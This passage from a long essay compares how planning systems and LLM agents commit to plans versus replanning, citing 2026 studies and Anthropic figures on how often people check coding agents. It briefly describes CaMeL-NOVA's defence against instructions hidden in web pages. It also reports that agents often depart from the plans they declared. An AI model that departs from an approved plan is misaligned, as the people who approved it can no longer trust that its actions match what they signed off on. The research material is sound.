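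Their smallest example is a person stuck on a roof after her ladder has fallen. If she calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back, and she can then climb down safely. She can also climb down without it, with a 40% chance of a fatal fall in the version that Thiébaux and Little (2008) wrote for a later competition. A planner that considers only the most likely outcome of each action treats climbing down unaided as safe, so it chooses this one-step plan over the two steps of calling for help and using the ladder. In 40% of runs she dies, which triggers replanning because the planner didn't predict it, but by then no plan can succeed.

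The version that treats every outcome as a separate action makes the same choice if it looks for the shortest plan. According to the blog post, it can find the safe route if it penalizes unlikely outcomes more. If the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability, climbing alone has a penalty of $-\ln 0.6 \approx 0.51$, while the two certain steps have none. But the post adds that this change still gives poor plans on many other problems.

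When correcting the sales records, overwriting the currency labels without keeping a copy is a step like the unaided climb. If the correction script turns out to be wrong, the next plan can't recover the old labels. Keeping a copy first makes the step reversible, as phoning for a spare did for the car. A planner can be optimistic about reversible steps, but should think through the possible results of irreversible ones before taking them. This requires far fewer branches than a complete branching plan.

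A planner could reconsider after every result and still weigh the risks of its next step, so replanning itself is not at fault in these examples. Yoon and colleagues tried one way of doing this. Their program simulates each available action repeatedly, with FF-Replan choosing the actions that follow, and compares the average results. In the climber's case, about four in ten simulated unaided climbs would end in death. The
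 method did considerably better than plain FF-Replan on block problems in which a block can explode and destroy what is beneath it. *Probabilistic Planning via Determinization in Hindsight* (Yoon, Fern and colleagues, 2008) describes a related method that outperformed FF-Replan on many problems, but also gives examples in which that method goes wrong.

Looking ahead takes computing time, and problems with dead ends remain hard even for programs that do it. On the exploding blocks problem in the 2004 competition, FF-Replan succeeded in at most 5 of 30 trials, and none of the other entrants succeeded in any. *Probabilistic Temporal Planning*, tutorial slides by Mausam, Smith and Thiébaux that use a planetary rover as their example, lists the drawbacks of replanning as dead ends, lost opportunities, safety and processing power, and for plans with conditional branches it lists only "very difficult".

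### Known goals and known possibilities

Every result so far assumes that the planner knows what might happen and what counts as success. Gao and colleagues start from a given set of options, and Dean and colleagues assume known probabilities for how long each job takes. Xiong and colleagues let the program learn how its surroundings behave, but assume that the correct description is among the hypotheses it can consider. FF-Replan receives a file that lists every action, outcome and the goal.

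The sales report example violates both assumptions. The faulty import was never among the 1,024 candidates, so more branches would not have helped, just as they would not have helped the BigTrak participants who had not thought of the correct rule. The goal also changed. Bandit problems with changing payoffs don't cover this case either, because their options stay the same and the goal is still the highest total payoff.

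The theory may undervalue checking results often. In the table for the search, the last five rounds save only five tests, which would rarely justify a person's time. But each round is also a chance to notice that the records disagree with the invoices, or that the manager has asked for the wrong repair. None of these theorems account for that benefit, because they all assume the goal is correct from the start.

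## How do fixed plans perform when AI systems run them?

In 2026, several groups had language models write complete plans for tasks that agents usually handle one step at a time. The plans did better than theory suggests they should, mostly on tasks whose surprises someone could list in advance. The theory suggests that a fixed plan should do much worse than replanning wherever results are informative, and that a branching plan should quickly become too large to write.

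### A plan written without seeing the screen

A computer-use agent looks at a screenshot, clicks or types something, and looks again. To protect the agent from instructions hidden in web pages, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a version called CaMeL-NOVA, in which the planning model never sees the screen. The planner receives the task, often a single sentence, and writes a complete branching plan as a program. A second model reads the screen while the program runs, but it can only answer questions that the planner wrote into the program.

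The plan repeats a pattern of observing, verifying and acting. The program first has the second model describe what is on the screen (*observe*). It then compares the description with a prediction, such as that a website is open rather than the desktop, and gets the answer OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN (*verify*). The program follows the branch for that answer and only then clicks or types, at coordinates the second model supplies (*act*). The plan for one task, browsing a natural products database, has one branch for an open website, one for the desktop, one for an empty browser page and one for anything else.

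Foerster and colleagues compared 886 fixed plans for computer use with 242 plans for AgentDojo, a simpler benchmark in which an agent calls ready-made functions such as sending an email. The computer-use plans were much longer, averaging 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, against 4.9 and 3.7 for AgentDojo. About half the steps in the average computer-use plan were fallbacks that any single run would skip. In AgentDojo, 79.4% of the branches depended only on values that the plan itself had set, compared with 9.4% for computer use. The other computer-use branches, about nine in ten, depended on information that the planner could not have when it wrote them.

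Even so, the plans average only 213 lines, because their branches rejoin and they use loops. In the natural products plan, every starting state leads to the same check for a cookie banner, and one loop tries four descriptions of the "accept" button in turn.

Some of these fallbacks came from general advice that Foerster and colleagues wrote into the planner's instructions after studying plans that had succeeded on the benchmark. The advice covered matters such as how to deal with cookie banners and what to do after a failed click. On a set of 60 tasks, plans written without this advice and without the verifying function solved 11, counting the best of three plans for each task. With both, they solved 35. Like the payroll procedure, the advice turns past surprises into branches. But the researchers drew it from the same benchmark they tested the system on, so results on unfamiliar software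 could well be worse.

The paper's headline result is that CaMeL-NOVA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from 109 of the 369 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark that uses browsers, office programs and other software. According to an appendix table, these are the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5, running as an unrestricted agent, had solved in one try of at most 15 steps. When Claude only read the screen, fixed plans solved 62 of the 109, counting the best of five plans for each task. With a single plan per task, they solved 31, or 28%.

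The single-plan figure is closer to what a user would get. Counting the best of five assumes that somebody can recognise the successful run and that the computer can return to its starting state between attempts. A plan that emails customers or overwrites sales records meets neither condition. The comparison is also unfair to the fixed plans because the researchers selected tasks that the unrestricted agent had already solved. This gives the agent a perfect score that it would probably not repeat on a second run, and it leaves out any task that only a fixed plan could solve. The 15-step limit also means that the 109 tasks are mostly short ones. Claude scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark with that limit, while its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%.

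A comparison using a smaller model avoids this selection. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, working unrestricted, solved 60 of the 339 tasks that OSWorld can check automatically. When a frontier model wrote one fixed plan for each task and UI-TARS only read the screen, they solved 51. With the best of three plans, they solved 77. A single plan without feedback solved only nine fewer tasks than UI-TARS did alone, but the model that wrote it was much stronger than UI-TARS.

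Each extra plan helped less than the one before. On Claude's 109 tasks, the number solved rose from 31 with one plan to 46, 57, 61 and 62 with five. If every plan had a 28% chance of solving any task, five plans would have solved about 81% of them, or 88 tasks ($1 - 0.716^5 \approx 0.81$). Even twenty plans per task solved only about 73%. The failures must be concentrated in tasks where the planner rarely predicts what it will need.

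The natural products task shows that the route through a website can be hard to foresee. The task starts on drugs.com, and the correct route goes through a page on drugs and medications, then a list of categories, and finally to natural products. The site's search returns no link with that title. A planner that can't see the site is unlikely to guess this route, and it tended to leave for another natural products database from its training data. Foerster and colleagues note that even people might need many attempts to find the page.

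Writing everything in advance also used more tokens, the fragments of text by which providers measure and bill model use. On a sample of 17 tasks, CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the unrestricted agent, though the totals for the planning systems cover up to five attempts at each task. CaMeL-NOVA's models produced about 35 times as much output as the unrestricted agent, largely because the planner had to write out branches that no run would use.

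A variant that called the planner again at every step used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unrestricted agent. With one attempt per task, it solved 20 of the 60 tasks, while CaMeL-NOVA solved 25. With five attempts, it solved 40 and CaMeL-NOVA solved 39. Reacting to every result doesn't always take this many tokens, since the unrestricted agent also does so and used the fewest of the three. The variant's planner still had no access to the screen. It received little more than the outcomes of yes-or-no checks, so it needed many queries, and each call sent it the whole history again.

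### Revising a plan only when a step fails

A planner can avoid computing unused branches by writing a single linear plan and rewriting it when something goes wrong, as FF-Replan did. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with agents that choose one step at a time.

One of their examples is the question of whether Google or Instagram's parent company has more employees. The plan has four steps: look up Google, look up Instagram, follow the link from Instagram to its parent company, and compare the two companies' employee counts. The planner doesn't need to know who owns Instagram, because the last step can refer to "the output of step 3". The result of step 3 fills in a detail without changing the plan.

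The experiment used about 3,000 questions. Some required a series of exact queries to a structured database of facts. Others came from the HotpotQA collection and required searches of Wikipedia, with up to five questions combined into one task. Four language models answered every question three times with each method, using the same tools, nearly identical instructions and the same ten worked examples. Under the full-plan method, the model wrote all its tool calls at once. If a call returned no valid result, the model saw what had happened so far and rewrote the rest of the plan, up to eight times. Under the step-by-step method, it saw every result before writing the next call. Both methods give the model the same history whenever it plans, so they differ only in how often it plans.

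The two methods were about equally accurate. Their scores were within four percentage points of each other in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. The full plan scored higher in 11 combinations and the step-by-step method in 9. Both methods did worse on questions that needed more steps, mostly to the same degree.

The step-by-step method typically used two to three times as many input tokens as full plans (the range was 1.3 to 4.7), because each call resends the tool descriptions and worked examples. On the dataset with 27 tools, GPT-4.1-mini read about 119,000 tokens per question step by step and 44,000 with full plans. CaMeL-NOVA had used more tokens than the unrestricted system it was compared with, but its plans had forty branches, while these plans had none and the models revised them only when needed.

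The results for HotpotQA contain both the clearest exception and the clearest sign of trouble with the step-by-step method:

| Model | Accuracy, full plan | Accuracy, step by step | Repeated a call, full plan | Repeated a call, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.572 | 0.604 | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.605 | 0.593 | 6.3% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.517 | 0.615 | 1.5% | 0.4% |
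| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.545 | 0.519 | 5.9% | 45.5% |

Qwen3 lost almost ten points with full plans. One possible reason is that the search tool for this dataset answers in words, and a plausible wrong answer doesn't count as a failure. A model working step by step processes that answer before its next search and may reject it, whereas a full plan uses it in the next search unchecked. This can't be the whole explanation, because the other three models used the same tool and two of them did slightly better with full plans.

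The last two columns give the share of tasks in which the model made exactly the same call at least twice. Gemini did this in nearly half of the tasks when it worked step by step. One task was to find out whether the director John Schlesinger was also a writer and film producer. Gemini queried his occupations, got an error, reworded the query slightly, got another error, and then sent the same query again. With full plans, after an error in the same task, Gemini switched to the other director in the question and worded its searches more precisely. Otani and colleagues suspect that having to write out the whole remaining plan makes a model consider more than the step that has just failed.

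These loops sometimes coincided with much lower scores. On two of the database sets, Gemini repeated calls in about a third of its step-by-step runs and scored 15 and 17 points lower than it did with full plans. But GPT-5-mini repeated calls in 39.5% of HotpotQA tasks and lost only about one point. Many of the loops therefore wasted tokens without making the answer wrong.

So many loops in recent models are surprising, because METR had found that o1 seldom repeated a failed action. The set-up may have contributed. Otani and colleagues had the models write their tool calls as structured text, because the providers' own tool-calling interfaces can't express a full plan. If models have learned to work step by step mainly through those interfaces, the experiment may understate how well they do it.

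Otani and colleagues tested whether reading every result gives an agent an advantage when tools are unreliable. They made the database accept only exact names and limited the search tool to the best-matching passage. Accuracy usually fell by similar amounts whether agents worked step by step or from full plans. The main exception was again Gemini, which lost 19.0 points on HotpotQA when working step by step and 6.5 with full plans. Its rate of repeated calls there rose to 66.9% when working step by step, compared with 13.9% with full plans.

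Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions about data and expect step-by-step planning to remain useful in exploratory work. They also cite *Select-Then-Decompose* by Liu and colleagues (2025), an earlier comparison on reasoning problems without tools. It found no consistently better method either, because results depended on the task.

### Outlines for web agents

On the web, researchers have mostly fixed only the outline of a task and let a model choose each click. Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026) tested this approach in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* using WebArena, a set of simulated websites. They first ran an agent without a separate planner on 381 tasks, five times with each of five models, and kept the 158 tasks on which all 25 attempts failed. For each of these, a planner wrote an outline from the task and a screenshot of the first page, and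 a second model carried it out, seeing the current page at every step. They compared this setup with a single agent that rewrote its plan before each action.

When the same model filled both roles, it rarely succeeded, and its success rate was about the same with fixed outlines as with replanning at each step. GPT-4.1-mini succeeded in 2.1% of runs with either method. Qwen2.5-VL succeeded in 2.1% with fixed outlines and 2.8% with replanning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 3.0% and 3.7%, respectively. With standard errors between 0.5 and 0.8 points, these differences could easily be chance.

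The two methods differed more in how many tasks Gemini solved at least once and how reliably it solved them. With constant rewriting, it solved 9.5% of the tasks at least once in five runs, compared with 5.7% with fixed outlines. But it solved those tasks in only 39% of the runs, compared with 53% with fixed outlines. GPT-4.1-mini showed no such difference.

Zambrano and colleagues found that the rewriting agents' failures included loops like those in Otani and colleagues' experiment. One agent had to reduce a product's price by 10%. It entered the correct new price but did not save it, then took 10% off the new price and kept repeating the reduction until it had used all 30 of its actions. Another agent, looking up a walking route, acted as if it had already clicked "Go" and waited for the result until its actions ran out. In both cases the agent rewrote its plan based on a mistake about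 what it had already done. A fixed outline gives the agent a next item to move on to, although it doesn't correct the mistake.

Only the fixed outlines had a separate planner, so some of the difference between fixed and rewritten outlines may come from dividing the work. When GPT-4.1-mini wrote fixed outlines for Gemini, 5.1% of runs succeeded, more than when either model worked alone with the same kind of outline.

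Zambrano and colleagues also conclude that planning made unachievable tasks achievable, since every arrangement solved a few of them. That seems too strong, because the number of tasks that no model had solved fell from 188 after one attempt per model to 158 after five, and was still declining. Further attempts without separate planning would probably have solved some of the 158 too.

Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, tested how AI agents perform when given nearly ideal outlines. They used 104 tasks on live websites for which experts had already marked the essential intermediate points. They turned these points into outlines of about three subgoals each and corrected them by hand. With these outlines, GPT-5-nano completed 36.4% of the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 29.2% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 17.3%.

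Most of the problems arose between the subgoals. About a third of GPT-5-nano's actions (34.2%) changed nothing on the page, and 32.0% of its direct jumps to a web address led to pages that did not exist. Revising the plan would not have prevented these errors. A fixed plan's low score on the web may therefore reflect the model that carries it out more than the plan itself. The models in all four studies date from 2025 or earlier. Stronger models would probably make fewer such errors, so planning would account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

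Aghzal and colleagues also let the models write their own outlines and revise them once if a subgoal failed. They report that GPT-5-nano completed substantially more subgoals and tasks after the revision, while Gemini gained very little. The revised outlines matched the experts' less closely. For outlines in ordinary language, the share of expert steps with an exact counterpart fell from 60.6% to 56.1%. This may be partly an artefact, because the model was instructed to omit completed steps if it kept the old plan. But the revised outlines were easier to carry out, presumably because the model had by then seen the site. CaMeL-NOVA's extra plans lack this advantage, because it writes the fifth plan with no more information than it had for the first.

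### What a failure trigger misses

These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tasks differ in whether a planner can list the unknowns beforehand. In the question about Instagram, the company's name is unknown when the plan is written, but the result will be a company. The possible states of a computer screen are more varied but mostly familiar, such as a closed browser or a cookie banner, and a planner can cover them with forty branches. A planner can't list the steps through an unfamiliar website in advance. A plan that specifies the clicks will often fail there, while an outline can still work because it leaves those choices to the model carrying it out.

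The tasks also differ in how easy failures are to detect. If a database has no relation called "employees", a query for it returns nothing, and Otani and colleagues can use that empty result to trigger replanning without a separate check. Websites rarely show an error after a wrong click, so Aghzal and colleagues had a language model judge after each subgoal whether the intended effect had appeared, and Foerster and colleagues had the planner write its own checks. Both methods require success to be defined in advance.

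None of these triggers is designed to react when a step succeeds but returns a surprising result. Suppose the database had contained an employee count for Instagram's parent company, but the count was ten years out of date. The call would return a valid number, the plan would compare it with Google's, and the answer could be wrong even though no step failed. In the sales report, the search for the faulty change also succeeded, although the change it found was correct.

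A branch for unforeseen results can help, depending on what it does. In CaMeL-NOVA's natural products plan, if the screen matches none of the three expected states, the program goes to where the address bar should be and searches the web anyway. Git's bisect command, by contrast, stops when a test script returns a code outside the expected range. A planner could end its last branch with a one-line instruction to stop and report, but this would only catch unexpected results in the things the plan checks.

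A broader trigger would react to surprise instead of failure. The planner would write down what it expects from each step and replan whenever the result differed. In routine work this would cost little beyond the comparisons. In research it would remove much of the saving. The biologists' results contradicted their predictions 53% of the time, and at that rate a ten-step plan would need about six rounds of planning ($1 + 9 \times 0.53 \approx 5.8$), against ten for an agent that plans before every step. Something would also still have to read every result. (How often an agent should replan when nothing has failed is a separate question, which the next section takes up.)

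The benchmarks are also poorly suited to testing goal revision. OSWorld runs a script that checks whether the computer has reached the required state. The question sets have stored answers, and Aghzal and colleagues' judge checks whether the agent has carried out the original instruction. An agent that found that a question relied on bad data, and said so instead of answering, would normally get the same score as one that gave up. The near-equal accuracy that Otani and colleagues found therefore can't show that a full plan is good enough when the goal may turn out to be wrong. It also can't show that an agent reading every result would notice the problem, because no task in the experiment gave credit for noticing.

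## Can an agent replan too often?

An agent that rewrites its plan after every result won't follow an outdated plan for long. But each rewrite takes time and tokens, and the new plan can be worse than the old one. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, propose that an agent should replan only when it expects the benefits of a new plan to outweigh these drawbacks.

### Weighing a new plan against its cost

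They define the expected gain as

$$A_{\text{plan}}(c_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[V(c_t, p_t) - V(c_t, p_{t-1})\right]$$

Here $c_t$ is the information the agent has at step $t$, $p_{t-1}$ is the plan it has been following, and $p_t$ is the plan it would write now. $V$ is the expected future reward under each plan. The gain can be negative. The formula takes an average, $\mathbb{E}$, because a language model may write a different plan each time.

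The cost has three parts:

$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The token cost is the length of the new plan multiplied by a price per token. The latency cost is what the agent loses while waiting for the plan. The noise cost covers instability, such as when an agent walks towards one subgoal, turns back for another and reaches neither. Its formula is $C_{\text{noise}} = k\, f_p\,(1 - \bar{Q}_p)$, where $k$ is a constant, $f_p$ is how often the agent replans and $\bar{Q}_p$ is the average quality of its plans. Frequent replanning therefore adds the most noise cost when the plans are poor, and none if they are perfect.

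In the sales report, replanning during the ten halving tests would only waste tokens. After the note on change 617, a new plan could prevent a wrong repair, which matters far more than saving a few thousand tokens.

An agent can't calculate these terms because it doesn't know how well a plan will work before trying it. Paglieri and colleagues vary how often agents plan and measure the reward instead of calculating the noise cost.

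### Planning every few steps

In one experiment, Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from 2024, wrote a new plan at every step, at longer fixed intervals, or never. Each version played two games 100 times. In one, a graph search, the agent moves between connected points towards a target but sees only the nearby connections, so it can run into dead ends. In the other, a simplified relative of Minecraft called Crafter, it gathers food, makes tools and fights monsters, with a reward for each of 22 achievements.

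Replanning at an intermediate interval worked best in both games. The table gives the Crafter results, including those for a smaller model that Paglieri and colleagues trained afterwards.

| Model | When it plans | Average reward | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B, untrained | never | 0.343 | 560 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | every 4 steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| Llama 70B, untrained | every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
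| Llama 8B, trained | never | 0.298 | 878 |
| Llama 8B, trained | when it chooses | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The differences in reward for the large model are modest. Planning at every step raised the reward by only 0.006 over never planning, and it used 69 times as many tokens. In the graph search, the agent that planned at every step also went straight back to the point it had just left most often. This fits the idea of instability, although Paglieri and colleagues note that longer prompts may also have distracted the model.

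They conclude that each task has an intermediate replanning frequency that beats both extremes. Their own result for Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicts this. The model did best in the graph search with no plan or a single plan at the start, perhaps because the game was too easy for it to need more.

Models told to plan only when necessary tended to plan either always or never, so Paglieri and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B in two stages. It first imitated 1,024 Crafter games in which a larger model had planned every 2 to 12 steps, then played the game and learned from the rewards. Without the imitation stage, the model scored lower when it learned to plan (0.210) than when it did not (0.274).

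The fully trained model slightly outscored the large one with 85% fewer tokens, but it had practised the game and the large one had not. It was still far from perfect at choosing when to plan. According to a model acting as judge, it completed 20% of its plans within 15 steps and dropped another 41% for a good reason, such as an approaching monster. It neither finished the other 39% in that time nor had a good reason to drop them.

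No agent finished Crafter by collecting a diamond on its own, but the trained agent did when people wrote its plans. They told it first to look for iron in the east, then to find a place for a crafting table and a furnace, put the two close together, and finally make an iron pickaxe and collect the diamond. They also had it seal itself in a cave with a stone block to survive the night, which no agent had done in training. Guiding the agent this way resembles re-decomposition, except that the agent still chose every action within each plan.

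People can steer such an agent further than it gets alone, but the diamond took about 20 attempts, so it is unclear how reliably they can do this. The result also depended on the second stage of training, since models without it followed people's plans less well. All these models are old, and the one that people steered is small. A stronger model would probably write better plans, so the four-step interval and the advantage of human plans may not carry over.

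### When the new plan arrives too late

Both games pause while the agent thinks, so replanning causes no delay in the game, but a robot's surroundings can change while it plans. In *When Replanning Becomes the Bottleneck*, Liu, You and colleagues (2026) built a controller called BRACE that decides whether to replan when a trigger occurs and limits the tokens and time for each new plan. They combined it with a program that shortens the planner's prompt by removing the parts the planner is least likely to need.

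On an easy navigation task, replanning made runs longer without improving the success rate. A simulated robot succeeded in 53.3% of runs whether it never replanned or replanned 4.5 times per run, but the time per run rose from about 0.1 seconds to 17.5 seconds.

A harder task, in which simulated robots hand over a shoe, did require replanning, and the new plans had to arrive quickly. The robots never succeeded either with a single plan or when they replanned about 30 times per run with full-length prompts. With BRACE and shorter prompts, they succeeded in 80% of runs, although they replanned about 37 times per run. The share of new plans that missed a quarter-second deadline fell from 27.6% to 4.6%. The paper lists ten runs per version for this simulator, so the 80% probably means eight runs.

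A real robot arm picking up fruit succeeded in 2 of 25 attempts when it followed a single plan. It succeeded in 6 when it could replan without restriction, which it did 3.4 times per attempt on average, and in 10 with BRACE, which replanned only 1.9 times. The number of replans is therefore a poor guide to whether an agent replans too often.

Liu and colleagues also studied *plan churn*, the share of planning calls that change the plan. BRACE can reduce it by imposing a minimum wait between calls or a minimum time for keeping a new plan. In a simplified test environment, the best version had neither wait and succeeded in 98.3% of runs. A three-step wait between calls lowered this to 81.7%, and keeping each plan for at least two steps lowered it to 75.0%. These results seem to contradict the paper's claim that modest waits make the agent more stable.

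Recognising quickly that the agent was stuck mattered much more. When the controller gathered evidence of this over three steps instead of one, success fell from 98.3% to 25.0%, and planning calls rose from 14 to 96 per run. Much of the replanning therefore probably happened because the agent was stuck, and forcing it to wait would not have helped.

Finishing plans on time did not make every task safer. When eight agents crossed a simulated intersection, BRACE cut the share of late plans from 100% to 4.7%, but near-misses rose from 24.7 to 29.2 per run. There were no collisions with or without BRACE.

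### Plans that agents don't carry out

A timely plan helps little if the agent ignores it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents follow their plans in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* They had three recent models write plans for household, web and programming tasks, then put each plan in the prompt of a step-by-step agent using the same model. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the checkable steps in order, allowing extra actions in between.

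The share of runs that passed ranged from 12.1% for Gemma on programming to 67.9% for DeepSeek on one of the two web benchmarks. Models kept to longer plans less often. On household tasks, Qwen kept to 36.5% of its plans with four or five steps, 9.5% of those with six or seven, and 1.2% of those with eight to ten.

Some of these departures may have been sensible. When a result makes a step pointless, an agent that skips it is replanning without announcing the change, and the check doesn't distinguish this from carelessness. The check is also rough. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.31 and 0.34 against two human annotators, though the annotators agreed with each other only slightly better (0.35). Even so, a person who approves an agent's plan can't assume that the agent will follow it.

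Oota and colleagues then used programs that force an agent to follow its plan. One program fixed the whole plan at the start, and another revised the remaining steps after each result. The fixed plan scored higher in 5 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. On programming tasks, revising the plan lowered Qwen's score by about 6 percentage points and Gemma's by about 8, but raised DeepSeek's by about 2. DeepSeek scored higher with revision on all four benchmarks, perhaps because it wrote better revisions. That would fit the noise formula, but three models are too few to tell.

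One highlighted gain, a rise from 48% to 92% success for DeepSeek on household tasks, comes from a program that carries out several complete plans and picks the most promising attempt. Better replanning alone therefore doesn't account for the gain. A program that divides the task into subgoals reached 84% without choosing among attempts, and 96% with three retries.

An agent may also struggle to judge whether a new plan is better than its current one. On the household tasks, a model's ratings of the plans barely predicted which would succeed, with correlations no stronger than 0.18. But most plans received high ratings, which leaves little room for a strong correlation.

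### Choosing only the next step

If frequent replanning can do harm, an agent might seem better off just picking a sensible next step each time. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, argue that this leads to early mistakes that the agent can't undo. They model such an agent as one that always takes the action with the highest immediate score:

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_a \hat{u}(s, a)$$

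where $\hat{u}(s,a)$ is the score of action $a$ in situation $s$. Deleting the currency conversion would score well under this rule, because the total for the test month would match at once.

Suppose the rule prefers action A to action B. One can construct a task in which A earns nothing and B leads, a step later, to a reward of $M$. The agent chooses A and misses the reward, which can be arbitrarily large. Keeping the ten best-scoring options open doesn't solve the problem, since the task can include ten options that score higher than B but earn nothing. These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't show how common such tasks are.

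Wang and colleagues had models answer questions by following links through a database of facts. They identified traps, links that score well at first but lead away from the answer. The step-by-step agent chose a trap as its first move in 55.6% of cases, and it recovered from its first error only 5.4% of the time. Their method, FLARE, simulates several sequences of moves, usually three steps long, and uses the outcomes to choose the first move. It fell into traps 17.8% of the time and recovered from 29.7% of first errors. When the researchers forced every method to make the correct first move, they all performed about equally well.

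FLARE replans after every step, like the agent that did poorly in Crafter. On household tasks it succeeded 77.8% of the time, compared with 73.5% for a similar search that committed to a whole sequence of steps. Frequent replanning seems to work better when an agent compares the consequences of its options before changing course.

Looking ahead requires some way to predict the consequences of actions, which is often missing in debugging and research. Many agents may already look ahead when they reason before acting. A model that had learned to do so through reinforcement learning succeeded in 77.4% of the household tasks, almost the same as FLARE. The database experiments also used old models, ranging from Llama 8B to GPT-4o.

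### What each trigger misses

An agent that doesn't reconsider its plan after every result needs a trigger, and every trigger misses something.

An agent that reconsiders its plan at a *fixed interval* doesn't respond to new results between checks. In the sales report, an agent that checked after every fourth result would reconsider after the fourth and eighth tests, when nothing needed to change. The note on change 617 was the eleventh result, so the agent might delete the conversion before its next check.

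A *failure* trigger wastes less effort, but it misses danger that has not yet caused a failure and steps that complete but produce a wrong result. In one version of the intersection simulation without BRACE, failures made up 1.6% of the triggers, while warnings of an unsafe situation made up 53.7%.

Replanning after a surprise would catch some of these cases. Paglieri and colleagues expect a new plan to be most valuable after a surprising observation or once the old plan is out of date, which happens sooner with detailed plans. But what counts as a surprise depends on what the agent predicted. The deliberate conversion would surprise an agent that predicted an arithmetic slip, but nothing would surprise one that predicted only that the search would find a change. Surprises also cause false alarms, as the biologists found when they repeated their experiments.

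A *broken assumption* can trigger replanning before anything fails or looks odd. The planner lists what must be true for the plan to work, and the agent checks the list as it goes. In one Crafter run, the trained agent tried to make an item without making sure it could reach the furnace it needed. Checking for a furnace would have exposed the problem before the attempt. For the sales report, the list might include "the stored records are correct", and comparing a few records with invoices would have shown this was false before anyone touched the code. Neither Paglieri and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues tested this kind of trigger.

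People rarely list assumptions they have no reason to doubt, which weakens this approach. The manager's team might well have left out the assumption about the records. Combining several triggers for replanning therefore seems sensible. An agent could check the listed assumptions before any step it can't undo, replan when a result contradicts a specific prediction, and reconsider the whole plan at long intervals in case something has changed unnoticed.

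## Can a person keep up, and at what cost?

A trigger can call a person instead of a model. In the sales report, a script could run the ten halving tests alone and a person could step in at the note on change 617, so she would delay the work only once or twice. If she also had to approve each test, the search would spend much of its time waiting for her.

A rough formula for the time a task takes from start to finish is

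$$T = n\,m + k\,(w + a)$$

Here $n$ is the number of steps, $m$ is the machine time per step, and $k$ is the number of results the person checks, which equals $n$ if she checks everything. For each result she checks, $w$ is the time before she notices it, and $a$ is the time she then spends reading it, deciding what to do and writing the next instruction. The formula assumes that the task pauses until she answers. Her labour cost depends only on $k \times a$, as long as she can do other useful work during the wait.

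### How long agents work between instructions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) gives figures for $m$ based on the length of turns in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A turn starts when the agent begins work and ends when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds for several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42. The number of users doubled between January and mid-February, which may explain the fall.

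The agent chooses its own steps within a turn, so a turn is not quite a bounded call. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that each instruction led to around ten actions on average and that a typical session had about four turns. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. So most users already re-plan between turns and leave the smaller steps to the agent.

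People also seem to be stepping in less often. Between August and December 2025, the average number of human interventions per session among Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. If we assume each intervention takes three minutes, the attention needed per session fell from about 16 minutes to 10.

The February study also sorted the reasons for stops and interruptions:

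| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To supply missing context or corrections | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | The user wanted to take the next step | 7% |
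| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, so users changed the requirements mid-turn in fewer than one turn in 200. This figure excludes goal revisions by users who wait for the turn to end, read the result and then ask for something different. Claude assigned the categories, and Anthropic could only partly check them because of users' privacy.

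Experienced users let the agent act without approval in over 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users. Together with the higher rate of interruptions, this suggests that they watch the agent and step in when something looks wrong. But watching also takes attention, and an agent writes faster than a person can read. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of 34 to 47 tokens per second for coding agents, against about 5.3 for an adult reading at 238 words per minute. At those rates, someone who watched the whole run could read at most a sixth of the agent's output.

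Reading afterwards isn't much easier. The June study found that Claude Code wrote an average of 2,400 words per turn, which would take ten minutes to read at that speed. It wrote about 3,200 words per turn in sessions with expert users and about 600 in sessions with novices. Experts therefore give fewer instructions for the same amount of work, but have more to read before each one. Users can safely skip some of the output, such as code or routine detail. Even so, a person who spends only three minutes on a typical turn can read about 700 words, with no time left to decide anything, so they have to skim the output or rely on a summary.

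She may also have to remember what the task was about. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at their own research organisation who regularly ran several coding agents at once, mostly to fill the time they would otherwise spend waiting. The interviewees missed moments when an agent had stalled or needed an answer, which lengthens $w$. They also lost track of which agent was working on which feature and struggled to recover the context after an interruption, which lengthens $a$.

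Long and colleagues then built a tool that shows which agents need attention and summarises what each has done. In a test, 16 developers completed small coding jobs at a 63% higher rate with the tool and reported less effort tracking agents and switching between them. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting an agent. The tool seems to have helped people find the right agent and catch up on its work, which is only part of replanning. The evidence on switching is also self-reported, so it doesn't provide a time in minutes for the formula.

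### How many agents can one person serve?
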